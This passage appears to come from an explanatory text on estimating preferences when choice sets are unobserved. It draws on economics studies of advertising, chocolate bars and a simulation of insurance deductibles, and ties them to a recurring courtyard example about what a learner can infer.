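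Economists have disagreed in this way about advertising. Barseghyan and colleagues describe a study of computer sales in which advertising makes shoppers aware of a computer without making them like it more. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) allows for both effects in its study of chocolate bars. If advertising has both effects, a rise in sales after a campaign doesn't show how many shoppers had been unaware of the product.

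Availability and preference may also share a hidden cause. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the example of a household whose shortage of cash may affect both what it wants and what it can afford. In the courtyard, residents who hate seeing grass trampled may have campaigned for the ban. The independent prior p(θ) p(c) would then be wrong, because a ban would be evidence about the residents' tastes.

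Crawford and colleagues explain that the methods they survey rule out choice sets that depend on unobserved preferences. One of these methods avoids modelling the choice set by comparing only options that were certainly available. The learner did this in the courtyard with the paved alley, where it compared only the alley and the detour to work out the value of a step. The method can recover preferences, but it gives no information about the constraint.

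Barseghyan and colleagues drop the independence assumption. They simulated 100,000 households choosing insurance deductibles. There were 101 deductibles, but each household could choose from only 30 or 70 of them. When availability was random, the data narrowed down the households' attitudes to risk quite well, even with 30 options. When cautious households could see only the safest options, the range of risk attitudes consistent with the data was wider, especially with 30 options.

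They suspect that this happens because cautious households can't respond to higher prices. If the price rose enough, a household would switch to a cheaper policy with a higher deductible, but none is on its list. Raising the price is like raising the stake in the courtyard, and the lack of response is a sign of the constraint. But the lack of response also hides how strongly those households feel about risk, so the learner has to infer their preferences from choices that the constraint doesn't affect.
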